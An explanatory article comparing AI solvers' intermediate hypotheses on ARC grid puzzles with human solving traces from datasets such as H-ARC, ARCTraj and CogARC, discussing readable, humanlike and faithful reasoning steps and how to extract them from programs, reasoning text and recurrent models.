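# Comparing AI Solvers' Intermediate Hypotheses with Human Problem-Solving Strategies

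## What is compared, and why a correct answer is not enough

Many AI systems solve a puzzle by forming a provisional answer and revising it, sometimes many times. Researchers compare those revisions with the steps people take on the same puzzle to learn how a system reached its answer and whether a person could follow the process well enough to check it.

Most of the evidence comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle gives the solver a few demonstration pairs, typically three, each made up of an input grid and the output grid it turns into. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. The solver has to infer the rule behind the pairs and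 apply it to a new input grid. It gets two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. The puzzles require only knowledge that children pick up by about the age of four, such as the idea of an object or simple counting.

ARC now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use the format above, but the rules in ARC-AGI-2 combine more steps. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the demonstration pairs with small games. The player sees a 64×64 grid and a list of legal actions, and has to work out both the rules and the goal by acting.

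### One puzzle and two rules that solve it

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a puzzle that is about as simple as the format allows. The input is a line of coloured cells and the output is a single cell. One person who solved it wrote the rule as "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input".

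A *solver* is any person or program that attempts the puzzle, and a "model" is an AI solver. Suppose a solver looks at the first pair and guesses that the output is the rarest colour. This guess is an *intermediate hypothesis*. In the second pair every colour appears exactly once, so no colour is rarest, and the solver drops the guess and tries the middle cell, which fits every pair. The *trace* is the ordered record of these steps (rarest colour, tie, middle cell). The *strategy* is the general procedure, which could be used on many other puzzles: propose a rule from one pair, test it on the next, and replace it when it fails. Another solver might reach the same rule by a different strategy, such as listing everything true of the first output cell and crossing out whatever does not hold for the others.

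Real traces are messier. Chollet and colleagues quote an intermediate hypothesis from the open model QwQ 32B's reasoning text on a different puzzle: "maybe each input row is being duplicated three times in the output". The excerpt shows this hypothesis partway through revision, with doubts appearing when the text reaches the third output row.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received the same line-of-cells puzzle as text, with digits standing for colours, and stated a rule that a person would be unlikely to write. The rule was to take the values that occur least often, sort them from low to high, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. It fits all the demonstrations and gives the correct output for the test. Beger and colleagues class it as "correct-unintended" because it works on the examples but is not the *intended rule*, the one the puzzle's designer had in mind.

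On the line 1, 4, 7, the middle-cell rule and the sorting rule, which picks the second smallest value, both return 4. On 7, 1, 4, the middle-cell rule returns 1 and the sorting rule still returns 4. A grader who sees only lines like the first gives both solvers full marks and cannot tell them apart. This problem is general, because a handful of examples always fits more than one rule. ARC's convention is to choose the simplest of these rules, preferring a short combination of basic ideas to a long one. But what counts as short depends on how the puzzle is presented, because sorting is trivial with digits but colours in a picture have no order to sort by.

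Sometimes the unintended rule fails on the test input. In another puzzle that Beger and colleagues describe, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a stack. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ranking the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and deleting the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration but produced a wrong grid on the test. The case differs from the Claude one only because the test input happened to be one where the unintended rule gives a wrong answer.

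### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish *performance*, the behaviour that an observer can measure, such as a score, from *competence*, the general ability that the test is meant to measure. The sorting rule shows performance without the competence the puzzle was meant to test. In the study by Beger and colleagues, about 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 model rested on such unintended or wrong rules, compared with about 7% for people.

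A low score can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored poorly on the games. The underlying model stayed the same. Both settings were in the *harness*, the software that shows a model each state of the game and carries its moves back. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed long histories so that they still fitted. With both enabled, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A model with a memory is arguably a different solver from one without, but the first score was still a poor guide to what the model could do.

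### The case for comparing steps

Looking at a model's steps is useful because people know, at least roughly, the strategies they use on puzzles and how those strategies tend to go wrong. Suppose a model's successive grids on the stack puzzle show the top object disappearing, then the bottom one, with everything else unchanged. A reader can recognise this as something a person would do and describe it as "find the two ends and delete them". Knowing the strategy, the reader can predict that the bottom object will go once the top one has. If the final grid lacks an object from the middle, the reader can also find the step where it vanished, which would be impossible from a score that only marked the answer wrong.

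The argument is good, but it proves a little less than it may appear to. A reader can do some of this even when the solver's steps don't resemble a person's. Claude's sorting rule is unlike anything a person wrote, but anyone who reads it can predict the failure on 7, 1, 4. Resemblance matters most where the steps are bare grids or internal numbers and the reader has to supply the description. The opening claim about people also needs care, because someone who has just solved a puzzle may describe a tidier process than the one they used.

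Three premises carry the argument, and each is an empirical matter:

1. Researchers can record the steps that people take. A recording catches clicks and spoken words, and a person who stares at the screen for a minute and then draws the whole answer leaves little behind.
2. Researchers can extract the steps that a model takes. This is easy when the model writes its hypotheses down, and harder for recurrent solvers, neural networks that refine an internal state by applying the same layers repeatedly.
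3. The extracted steps are the ones that the model uses to reach its answer.

The comparison requires a record of how people solve the problem and a way to extract the model's intermediate steps. Researchers would quickly notice if either were missing. They could much more easily miss that the extracted steps play no part in the model's answer. The comparison would still produce a score, possibly a high one, but the score would not reflect how the model reached its answer.

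### Readable, humanlike and faithful

Discussions of AI reasoning often confuse three claims about a model's steps, though any one of them can be true without the other two. Steps are *readable* if a person can put each one into words. They are *humanlike* if they resemble the steps people take on the same puzzle. They are *faithful* if they reflect the computation that produced the answer.

A program's steps would be only readable if it looked up the answer grid in a stored list and then attached a written rule about sorting colour codes. Anyone could read the rule, but no person would have thought of it, and the program didn't use it to produce the grid. Claude's rule for the line of cells could be a mild case of this. The rule matches the grid, but the middle-cell rule would have produced the same grid, so the match doesn't show whether Claude sorted anything.

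A solver can easily resemble people by accident. For example, a solver that runs longer on exactly those puzzles where people are slow has humanlike pacing. But its run times contain no readable hypothesis, and the match might arise only because large grids take both people and solvers longer.

The third case is real. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, compares two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning state between moves and compresses long conversations. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Compression may account for part of the difference, but the preserved state is by construction part of the computation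 and seems to affect the score. Outsiders cannot read that state, so they cannot tell whether any of it resembles human reasoning.

Some systems have two of the properties. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, an ARC solver with no neural network. An evolutionary search varies small programs and favours those that describe the examples most compactly. A person can read the winning program, and it is faithful because running it produces the answer. But few people would recognise the search as their own way of finding a rule.

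The ARC-AGI-3 agents that Frieder (2026) built and described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* are harder to place. Each agent tests hypotheses about a game with short batches of actions, then saves confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and scripts worth reusing in files. The files survive when the model's working text fills up and has to start afresh. This is close to an ideal record of intermediate hypotheses, because the agents learn about a game only through the working text and the files, so the notes could affect later moves. Someone would have to test whether a particular note did affect a particular move, for instance by changing the note and watching what the agent does next.

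### What high scores leave open

Scores on all three versions are now high. The ARC-AGI-1 figure below comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the field as of February 2026. The others come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the competition results of December 4, 2026.

| Version | Score | Solver and conditions |
|---|---|---|
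| ARC-AGI-1 | above 96% | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Yi-Chia Chen's competition entry, on the private puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.2, Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra, Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra, Provider Adapter harness |

Scores have risen fast. The winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2 a year earlier was 24.03%. Buntz (2026) recalls in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every frontier system tested scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. As a rough human reference, Vahdati and colleagues put the average individual at 60% on ARC-AGI-2, although at least two people solved each puzzle.

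Vahdati and colleagues proposed judging such scores by how far they fall from one version of ARC to the next and by the computing cost per puzzle. In their data, the scores of every family of methods fell by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which they took as a sign of a shared weakness in combining rules. The price of a high ARC-AGI-1 score fell about 390-fold in a year, from $4,500 a puzzle to about $12, though they attributed much of the drop to running fewer attempts in parallel.

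The first axis measured competence indirectly. A solver that had only learned the patterns of one puzzle set should do poorly on the next, and for some years solvers did. Now that the best scores are near the ceiling on each version, the first axis mostly no longer provides this evidence. The cost axis still separates solvers, but a cheap answer can rest on an unintended rule as easily as an expensive one.

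ARC-AGI-3 scoring reflects a little of the solving process because it rewards using fewer actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the metric compares the number of actions a solver needs on each level with the number needed by people playing the game for the first time. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. So it was not simply following the typical human path move by move, but the action count doesn't show what it was doing instead.

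High scores make the question of process more pressing because two solvers that both score 95% may use different rules on many of the puzzles they get right, and the failures that would expose the difference are becoming rarer. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that the reasoning of frontier models was still tied to the knowledge in their training data, and that this had opened new ways for a benchmark to leak into a model even when its test puzzles stay private. A correct grid does not show whether such a leak helped produce it.

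The harness results make the problem more serious, because GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a reasoning state that outsiders cannot inspect. But high scores do not seem to require such opacity. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's mechanism as a program, test its predictions against what had already happened, revise it and use it to plan. The method reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8, after Claude Fable 5 reran the games that went badly, and it produced programs that people can read.

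## Recording how people solve the puzzles

Zeng and colleagues had models write programs, which cover the AI side of the comparison. To record the human side, researchers usually put the puzzle on a web page with a small drawing editor and save every click until the person submits an answer.

Most of the recorded human steps on ARC come from three public datasets: H-ARC, ARCTraj and CogARC. Their puzzles overlap, but "step" means something different in each, so any comparison with a model depends on the meaning used in the dataset.

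An earlier collection, LARC, focused on written descriptions. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) had people play a two-person game. A describer saw the puzzle and wrote down what to expect in the input, how big the output grid should be and how to make it. A builder then drew the output from the description without seeing the examples. At least one description worked for 354 of the 400 puzzles. LARC is a good source on the concepts people use, but a weaker one on how they found the rules, because describers could read earlier successful descriptions of the same puzzle before writing their own. LARC also stores the builders' drawing sequences, but the builders were carrying out a rule they had been given.

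### Choices that shape the record

When choosing puzzles for such a dataset, researchers on a limited budget have to balance the number of puzzles against the number of people they observe on each. Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and flexible*, gave 95 people ten puzzles each from a set of 40, so about 24 people saw each puzzle. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, extended that study to all 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, 400 from the training set and 400 from the harder evaluation set. They recruited 1,729 people and gave most of them five random puzzles, so each puzzle had only 10 to 12 participants.

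CogARC instead collects many people's attempts at a small set of puzzles. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, chose 75 training puzzles and asked each participant to get through as many as possible in two hours. In the larger of their two experiments, roughly 170 people attempted each puzzle. Common mistakes are easier to identify in a group that size than in a group of ten, where two people may make the same mistake by coincidence.

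Ahn and colleagues kept only puzzles whose input and output grids are the same size. This makes drawings easier to compare, but it removes the choice of output size, which people otherwise make early and visibly. In H-ARC, the output starts as a 3×3 black square, and a third of first actions changed its size.

H-ARC's editor lets people colour one cell or a selected block, flood-fill a region, copy part or all of the test input, undo and reset. ARCTraj comes from O2ARC, a web editor that also has commands to move, rotate and flip an object. CogARC's editor offers little beyond colouring tiles, copying the whole input and starting over.

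All three datasets contain timestamped actions in order. A researcher can also log what the person has on screen. In CogARC's first experiment, the examples stayed visible throughout, so there was nothing to log. In the second, the examples were on a separate screen that people opened with a button, and the log contains each switch between the examples and the drawing.

H-ARC and CogARC both allow three attempts, with no feedback except right or wrong. The extra attempts help researchers study revision, because a rejected submission is a hypothesis that the person was willing to commit to, and the log shows what they tried next. On H-ARC's training puzzles, the average success rate was 59.9% after one attempt, 72.6% after two and 76.2% after three. Early in the study, about 8% of wrong second and third submissions repeated an earlier one, so LeGris and colleagues blocked repeats. After that,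 every attempt had to be a new grid, but it may not have reflected a new idea, since a person who had run out of ideas still had to submit something.

The last decision is whether to ask participants to describe the rule in words. H-ARC asks for this after the first submission and before any feedback. ARCTraj and CogARC record only participants' actions.

Dropouts also affect H-ARC. About 11% of participants on the training puzzles left before finishing, as did about 26% on the evaluation puzzles. The remaining traces probably over-represent people who found the puzzles manageable, especially on the harder evaluation set.

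### What one logged step means

| Dataset | Puzzles | People | One logged step | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | 800 | 1,729 | A cell edit or the use of a drawing tool | Submissions, written rules |
| ARCTraj | 400 | About 100, or more than 300 | A selection, or an operation on the selected region | Success labels |
| CogARC | 75 | 40 and 220 | A timed change to one tile's colour | Submissions, example viewing in the second experiment |

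Suppose a puzzle requires sliding a red 3×3 square three columns to the right. Somebody working cell by cell makes eighteen edits, nine to erase the old square and nine to paint the new one. In O2ARC the same person can select the square and press Move three times, so the trace has four steps instead of eighteen, even though the rule and the answer are the same.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared their *ARCTraj* dataset with H-ARC on the 400 training puzzles. Operations on objects made up 15.2% of actions in ARCTraj (37.7% excluding selections) and 0.9% in H-ARC. In ARCTraj, 43.7% of the grids that people passed through appeared in more than one trajectory, compared with 11.4% in H-ARC. Kim and colleagues interpret this overlap as a sign that people share intermediate reasoning states.

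The editor alone could produce much of that gap. Two people who press Move three times produce identical grids at every step, but if they instead painted the nine red cells in opposite orders, they would share only the first and last grids, even if they had the same idea. ARCTraj's traces are also much shorter, at about 8 actions each without selections, compared with about 30 in H-ARC, so the first and last grids make up more of each trace. In both datasets, the average person has more than one trajectory per puzzle, so some of the overlap may come from people repeating themselves. A fair test would involve giving the same people both editors.

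The ARCTraj paper also leaves the number of participants unclear. Kim and colleagues report more than 300 in one passage and about 100 in another, and their comparison table lists 100. The table also gives an average of 13.9 participants per puzzle, which makes 5,560 pairings of a person with a puzzle. That works out to about 56 puzzles per person if there were 100 participants, and fewer than 19 if there were more than 300. With the smaller number, the habits of a few frequent participants could account for much of the agreement.

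Object-level logs allow analyses that would be awkward with logs of individual cell edits. Kim and colleagues looked at what people select, which colours they use and which combinations of region and operation recur.

Most selections were small, from a single cell up to 3×3, and squares and bars were the most common shapes. This could reflect how people divide a grid, but it could also arise because ARC's designers like compact objects and a tool that selects rectangles makes squares and bars easy to pick. Kim and colleagues also counted the selections before each operation. There was one in 63.7% of cases and no more than four in 91.1%, which they interpret as a quick look around before acting. But every operation needs at least one selection, so only the cases with more than one, just over a third, could be evidence of looking around.

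The colour analysis mostly describes the puzzles. In 266 of the 400 puzzles, every colour in the answer appears in the test input. The other 134 also need a colour from the example outputs, and none needs a colour found only in the example inputs. People generally painted with colours from these same sources. But the log doesn't record where a person got a colour, so someone who took blue from the second example looks the same as someone who wanted a new colour and happened to click blue.

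The third analysis is the most useful for comparing strategies. Kim and colleagues define a *shared intention* as an operation that several people apply to the same region of the same puzzle. Two people who select the red 2×2 square in the lower left corner and turn it blue share an intention even if they do everything else differently. On most puzzles, many trajectories followed similar paths, and the puzzles with the least variety tended to have one obvious way to proceed.

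### Timing, overlap and wasted edits

CogARC has no object commands, so its analyses rely on timing and on which tiles people changed. In the first experiment, 40 people worked through the 75 puzzles while an experimenter supervised by video call, and they solved 89.5% within three attempts. In the second, 220 people worked online without supervision and solved 80.1% of the puzzles they completed. That figure excludes 13 recruits who solved ten puzzles or fewer, and puzzles that somebody solved without opening the examples.

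Ahn and colleagues scored each puzzle's difficulty from 1 (right on the first attempt) to 4 (never right) and averaged the scores across people. In the online experiment, difficulty correlated with deliberation time (0.69), the gap between seeing a puzzle and making the first edit, and with edit similarity (−0.83). Edit similarity is the average overlap between two people's edits, measured by the Jaccard index. Each edit is a tile position plus a colour, and order doesn't count. Ahn and colleagues conclude that people's approaches vary more on harder puzzles.

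The second correlation is weaker evidence about strategy than its size suggests. On an easy puzzle, nearly everyone draws the same final grid, so most of their edits match regardless of where they started or how they found the rule. On a hard puzzle, people submit different grids, which is enough to make their edits differ. Because the measure ignores the order of edits, it can hardly distinguish people who worked differently from people who gave different answers. Computing the overlap only among people who submitted the same grid would be more informative.

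Two further measures track the drawing process. The first is the distance, after each edit, between the current grid and the grid the person eventually submitted on that attempt, which is roughly the number of tiles that still have to change. One sentence in the results describes it as the distance to the correct solution, but the methods and the plots use the submitted grid. That makes more sense, because someone confidently drawing a wrong answer moves steadily towards it, and measuring against the correct grid would make that look like confusion. The drawback is that every curve ends at zero by construction, so only its shape is informative.

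The other measure is *normalized extra steps*, the number of edits before the first submission divided by the fewest that could have produced the submitted grid. Ahn and colleagues calculate that minimum from both the test input and a blank grid, and take the smaller value. If the submitted grid differs from the input in 6 tiles and from a blank grid in 20, the minimum is 6, and a person who made 9 edits scores 1.5. The score is the same whether the three extra edits were slips of the mouse or came from a rule that the person tried and gave up.

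Difficulty had essentially no correlation with extra steps (−0.01) or grid size (0.05). Together with the result for deliberation time, this suggests that puzzles are hard mostly because the rule is hard to find, and that people do much of the work of finding it before they start to draw.

As the online session went on, people began drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate, and Ahn and colleagues mention fatigue as one possible cause. A trace from someone's seventieth puzzle may therefore show a more hurried solver than a trace from their third. This is less of a concern in H-ARC, where most people did five puzzles.

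### Mistakes that people share

People often make the same mistakes on ARC puzzles, even though an enormous number of wrong answers are possible. Ahn and colleagues counted a mistake as common if at least five people submitted the same wrong grid on their first attempt. On one puzzle, which involves completing a rotated pattern, 54 people got the answer right and 71 gave one of three common wrong answers.

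In another puzzle, the solver has to turn every connected group of fewer than three same-coloured tiles green. Two wrong answers were common, and most people who gave them drew them as directly as others drew the right answer. Some people who gave the second wrong answer took a longer path. They seem to have started over partway through and made the same mistake again.

Do, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *From Priors to Predictions*, suggest where these two answers come from. Some people recoloured the blue and grey regions, others recoloured only the blue ones, and all of them left the orange region unchanged. A solver who thought that only colour mattered and ignored the size of each group of tiles would do the same. Do and colleagues model such assumptions with small neural networks. Before training a network on a puzzle's examples, they fix what it treats as one unit, which can be a single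 tile, a connected region or all the tiles of one colour. Networks given unsuitable units can make mistakes much like people's.

This makes the colour-only rule a plausible explanation, but doesn't establish that people followed it, because another false rule could produce the same grid. A sentence from each participant explaining their answer would have helped, but CogARC doesn't include any.

A wrong answer shared by a model and a person is usually better evidence that they used the same rule than a shared correct answer. All correct solvers submit the same grid whatever rule they used, but fewer rules produce any particular wrong grid. The exception is when people copy a grid already on the screen, as they did in about one in ten wrong submissions in H-ARC. They most often copied the test input, which looks in the log as if they thought the puzzle's rule was to change nothing, but it seems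 more likely that they gave up.

Models can miss the correct answer by as much as people do and still make different errors. LeGris and colleagues compared people's wrong grids with those of two 2024 solvers, one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other GPT-4o. Among wrong grids of the right size, people and both models missed the correct answer by the same average distance, 0.19 on a scale adjusted for grid size. The average distance between a human error and a model error was 0.25.

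### What the edits leave out

In the line-of-cells puzzle, a person can switch from the rarest-colour guess to the middle-cell rule without touching the mouse. The log would contain perhaps twenty seconds of inactivity followed by one edit. The log would be the same for someone who saw the middle-cell rule at once but was interrupted before making the edit.

People normally pause before their first move. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, they took an average of 36 seconds to make it, on puzzles that took about three minutes in total. The average in CogARC's supervised experiment was 22 seconds. Online, the median was 25 seconds, but the standard deviation was over 22 minutes, so a few people had evidently left the task for a while. LeGris and colleagues tried to measure thinking throughout an attempt by adding up all pauses longer than five seconds, excluding the time people spent writing.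 For people who reached the right answer, this came to 66 seconds per attempt on training puzzles and 97 seconds on evaluation puzzles. A pause may indicate that someone was thinking, but it doesn't show which hypotheses they considered and dropped.

Another problem is that people may choose a drawing order for convenience. In the stack puzzle, where the top and bottom objects have to be deleted, a person may delete the bottom one first simply because the cursor is there. In a puzzle that involves lining up coloured boxes, Johnson and colleagues recorded some people copying the input and moving the pieces, and others drawing the answer from scratch, one object at a time. These two routes don't imply different rules. Across all 40 puzzles, the action sequences of two people who solved the same puzzle differed on average by 74 insertions, deletions or substitutions. Some of that variety may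 reflect strategy, but a lot of it must be convenience.

One way to reduce this noise is to keep only the grids that many people pass through. Johnson and colleagues called these bottleneck states and found that they tended to show whole objects in place. On the H-ARC website, LeGris and colleagues provide a graph of all the grids people visited for each puzzle, so anyone can look for bottlenecks.

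Some steps exist only because of the editor. Kim, Lee and Kim (2024), in *Addressing and Visualizing Misalignments in Human Task-Solving Trajectories*, tried to measure how much of ARCTraj these steps account for. They call a grid popular if enough trajectories visit it. The usual threshold is the square root of the number of trajectories, so five visits are enough when there are 25. They treat the actions between two popular grids as serving one intention, then check whether a single available command could have achieved the same result.

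In one puzzle the answer is the smallest rectangle in the input, cut out of the grid. O2ARC has no crop command, so people copy the rectangle, paste it and resize the grid, and the log contains several steps for what was probably one idea. Missing commands like this affected only 4.15% of intentions but 27.54% of all actions. In other cases people didn't use a command that was available. One participant moved an object sixteen times, one cell at a time, when copying and pasting would have taken two actions. Roundabout sequences like this made up another 11.30% of actions. A naive comparison would count all sixteen moves as steps in the person's reasoning, and a model that moved the object in one action would look unlike a human.

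These percentages depend on the assumption that popular grids show what people intended. A sensible route can look like a detour just because few people took it. The method also counts a wrong final grid as a sign of a wrong intention, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a misunderstood puzzle from a correct idea drawn badly.

### Viewing logs, written rules and games

Recording more than edits can narrow some of these gaps. CogARC's second experiment put the examples behind a button and logged when people viewed them. A person who draws half the answer, goes back to the examples for ten seconds and then erases everything has very likely tested a rule and rejected it. The edits alone would show only a pause and a reset. The viewing log records the time and length of the visit, but not what the person looked at or concluded. Putting the examples behind a button also changes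 the task slightly, because people have to remember them while they draw.

Asking solvers to write down their rule can separate hypotheses that lead to identical drawings. On a line where the middle-cell rule and Claude's sorting rule give the same cell, a researcher could not tell which rule a solver used from a log of edits or viewing, but could tell from one sentence written by the solver. When Johnson and colleagues asked people for such sentences, those who had solved the same puzzle used noticeably similar words, so the descriptions are consistent enough to compare.

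People write down their rule only after they have drawn an answer, so their descriptions may leave out ideas they abandoned along the way. In H-ARC, participants write a second description only after a later correct answer or their final failure. Someone who succeeds on the third attempt therefore submits three grids but describes only two rules, and the hypothesis behind the second grid goes unrecorded. People who failed often wrote something like "I have no idea", so the descriptions are least informative where the reasoning went wrong. Asking people to think aloud while they work would capture more of the abandoned ideas, but it might change how they solve the puzzle.

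Interactive puzzles make some of a player's reasoning visible, because the player has to act to learn the rules. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers a study of 458 people who played the games in person in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game. The public release contains 342 step-by-step replays of 25 games. If a player presses a key just to see what moves, the replay records that test, which the player would have done mentally on an older ARC puzzle. But a mistake can look the same as a test in the replay. Two of the eleven people who played the game cd82 never got past its second level, and although the replays contain every move they made, a reader still has to guess what they thought the rules were.

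## Extracting a model's intermediate hypotheses

Researchers can save far more from a model than from a person, including everything it writes and, if they have its weights, every number it computes. Turning this material into hypotheses is harder, and the method depends on the solver. Some solvers write their rule as a program, so the researcher saves each version. Others reason in text, and the researcher picks out the sentences that propose or reject a rule. A recurrent solver writes nothing until it finishes, so the researcher passes its internal state through the output layer early to get a provisional grid, called a *decoded prediction*.

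### Rules that a computer can run

Researchers usually extract explicit rules through a loop in which the model proposes a rule, a computer runs it on the examples, and the model revises it after seeing the errors. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, built an early version around GPT-4. In each round, the model proposed up to five rules, and the computer scored each by the share of examples it got right. The model then received the examples that the best rule had got wrong, each with its input, the expected output and the rule's actual output. The loop stopped when a rule fitted every example, or after three rounds.

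In one puzzle about lists of numbers, GPT-4's first rule was "Remove the value 2 from the input list." After seeing the errors, it changed the rule to remove a 6 if there was one, and otherwise a 2. The model tended to add exceptions like this to its first rule and seldom started again, so it failed when the first rule was completely wrong. Still, using three rounds of five rules instead of a single attempt at one rule raised the share of list puzzles fully solved from 42.4% to 61.2%, and the share on a 5×5 version of ARC from 3.8% to 14.6%.

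For both kinds of puzzle, the rule was an English sentence, which GPT-4 translated into a Python program for the computer to run. The researcher therefore has two versions of each hypothesis, but only the program is scored. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues read some of the programs and found that they often matched the sentences. The model was much worse at applying its rules without the computer. On a task of translating invented words into sequences of symbols, the share of problems solved fell from over 80% to almost zero. So a model can write down a rule that it could not have applied itself to produce the answer.

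By 2025 such loops were common enough that Chollet and colleagues called them the defining theme of that year's ARC competition. One entrant, Jeremy Berman, evolved rules in English, while another, Eric Pang, evolved Python programs and built a library of reusable parts.

*Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes ABPR, a system that gives the model more detailed feedback. The model writes its rule in Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of logical statements. ABPR records how the program reached its output as a tree of goals and subgoals, including the values involved and whether each goal succeeded.

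They illustrate the benefit with a rule for whether one point in a chain can be reached from another. The chain runs from a to b to c to d, but the faulty rule allows at most two links. An ordinary error report shows only that the rule failed to reach d from a. The tree shows that the rule got from a to b and then checked for a direct link from b to d, when it should have been applied again from b.

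Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 34.03% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on the first pass, 49.17% when it could revise after ordinary error reports, and 56.67% when it also received the trees. ABPR raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, from 85.00% to 98.33%.

### One rule across four programs

Qiu, Zou and colleagues print four successive programs for one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Its grids have shapes in the main area and red and green bars along the bottom row. All four programs contain the same basic rule but differ in the details. They turn the shapes above red bars grey, count them, add that many copies of a shape above each green bar, and erase the bottom row.

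| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to find the bars | Row 30, four fixed columns | Last row, four fixed columns | Last row, four fixed columns | Any red or green segment in the last row |
| Counting shapes above red bars | Can count a shape repeatedly | Counts each shape once | Can count a shape repeatedly | Counts each shape once |
| What to copy above green bars | The highest shape | The highest shape | The highest shape | Every shape |
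| What makes a shape | Touching cells that are not 0 | Touching cells of any colour | Touching cells of any colour | Touching cells of one colour |

The second program replaces the first program's fixed row number with "the last row" and removes its double counting. The fourth makes larger changes. It finds the bars wherever they are, copies every shape and defines a shape differently. A person might describe the new definition as realising what counts as an object.

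Programs 2 and 3 also show why a researcher should run each version as well as read it. Both look close to the final rule when read, but neither copies any shapes. When asked for touching cells of any colour, the grid library they use returns the whole grid, including the background, as a single object. The programs then discard that object because its colour matches the background. With no shapes found, both programs only erase the bottom row, so the rewrite from Program 2 to Program 3 doesn't change the output.

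A rule's wording can also change without changing its output on a particular grid. For example, if identical shapes sit in an unbroken stack, spaced four rows apart, copying only the highest one upwards gives the same picture as copying all of them. Whether the researcher counts this as a new hypothesis, and therefore as a revision, depends on whether they compare rules by their text or by their outputs.

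The order of the versions can also be misleading. ABPR runs eight of these loops in parallel, each with up to nine repairs, and selects two final programs by a vote. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes SOAR, which writes Python programs for ARC and chooses which one to revise next partly by its accuracy so far and partly to explore neglected options. Its history is therefore a tree. A researcher could trace the winning program back through its earlier versions and compare that sequence with a person's attempt, but this would leave out every abandoned branch, while the person's record includes at least some of their dead ends.

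### Reasoning text

Many models write at length before they answer. Chollet and colleagues suggest reading this text as a program in natural language, in which each passage takes the model from one state to the next. To extract hypotheses from it, a researcher has to decide which sentences propose a rule, which test one and which reject one. QwQ 32B is clearly proposing a rule when it suggests that each row is "being duplicated three times". Claude Opus 4.5 is testing one when it writes that it will "verify the center point at row 9, column 15", but it may have stated that rule several paragraphs earlier or not at all.

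The amount of reasoning text can vary widely even when the puzzle and the answer are the same. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Deep Think was probably set to explore and recheck more, so a higher step count doesn't necessarily mean that the puzzle was harder for it. Raw counts of hypotheses are therefore a poor basis for comparing a model with a person.

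Unlike a program, the text can't be run to produce the grid, so it may not be faithful.

### Reading a grid from a recurrent solver

Recurrent solvers produce no sentences to classify, but researchers can inspect their state after every update. The best-known example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang, Li and colleagues trained on ARC, Sudoku and mazes (*Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, 2025). It is tiny by current standards, with 27 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

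HRM keeps two internal states. A low-level module updates the fast state at every timestep. A high-level module updates the slow state only once every T timesteps, and one such stretch is a cycle. After N cycles, the output layer turns the slow state into an answer. If x is the encoded puzzle and i is the timestep, the updates are:

```
fast(i) = f_L( fast(i-1), slow(i-1), x )    at every timestep
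slow(i) = f_H( slow(i-1), fast(i) )         if i is a multiple of T
slow(i) = slow(i-1)                         otherwise
answer  = f_O( slow(N*T) )
```

One segment consists of two cycles of two timesteps each, so the fast state changes four times and the slow state twice. The model can then carry both states into another segment and improve its answer, for up to 16 segments in the published setup. During training, the model learns from the error in its answer at the end of every segment.

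The difficulty for anyone who wants a grid at every timestep is that the slow state often hasn't changed since the previous one. Wang and colleagues get round this with a trial update:

```
trial(i) = f_H( slow(i), fast(i) )
grid(i)  = f_O( trial(i) )
```

In the middle of a cycle, a trial update of the slow state shows the grid the model would produce if that state updated immediately. At the end of a cycle, the slow state has just taken in the fast one, so the trial repeats that update. The trial state is discarded in both cases. The decoded grid is a reasonable estimate of where the computation is heading, but the model never uses it in its next step.

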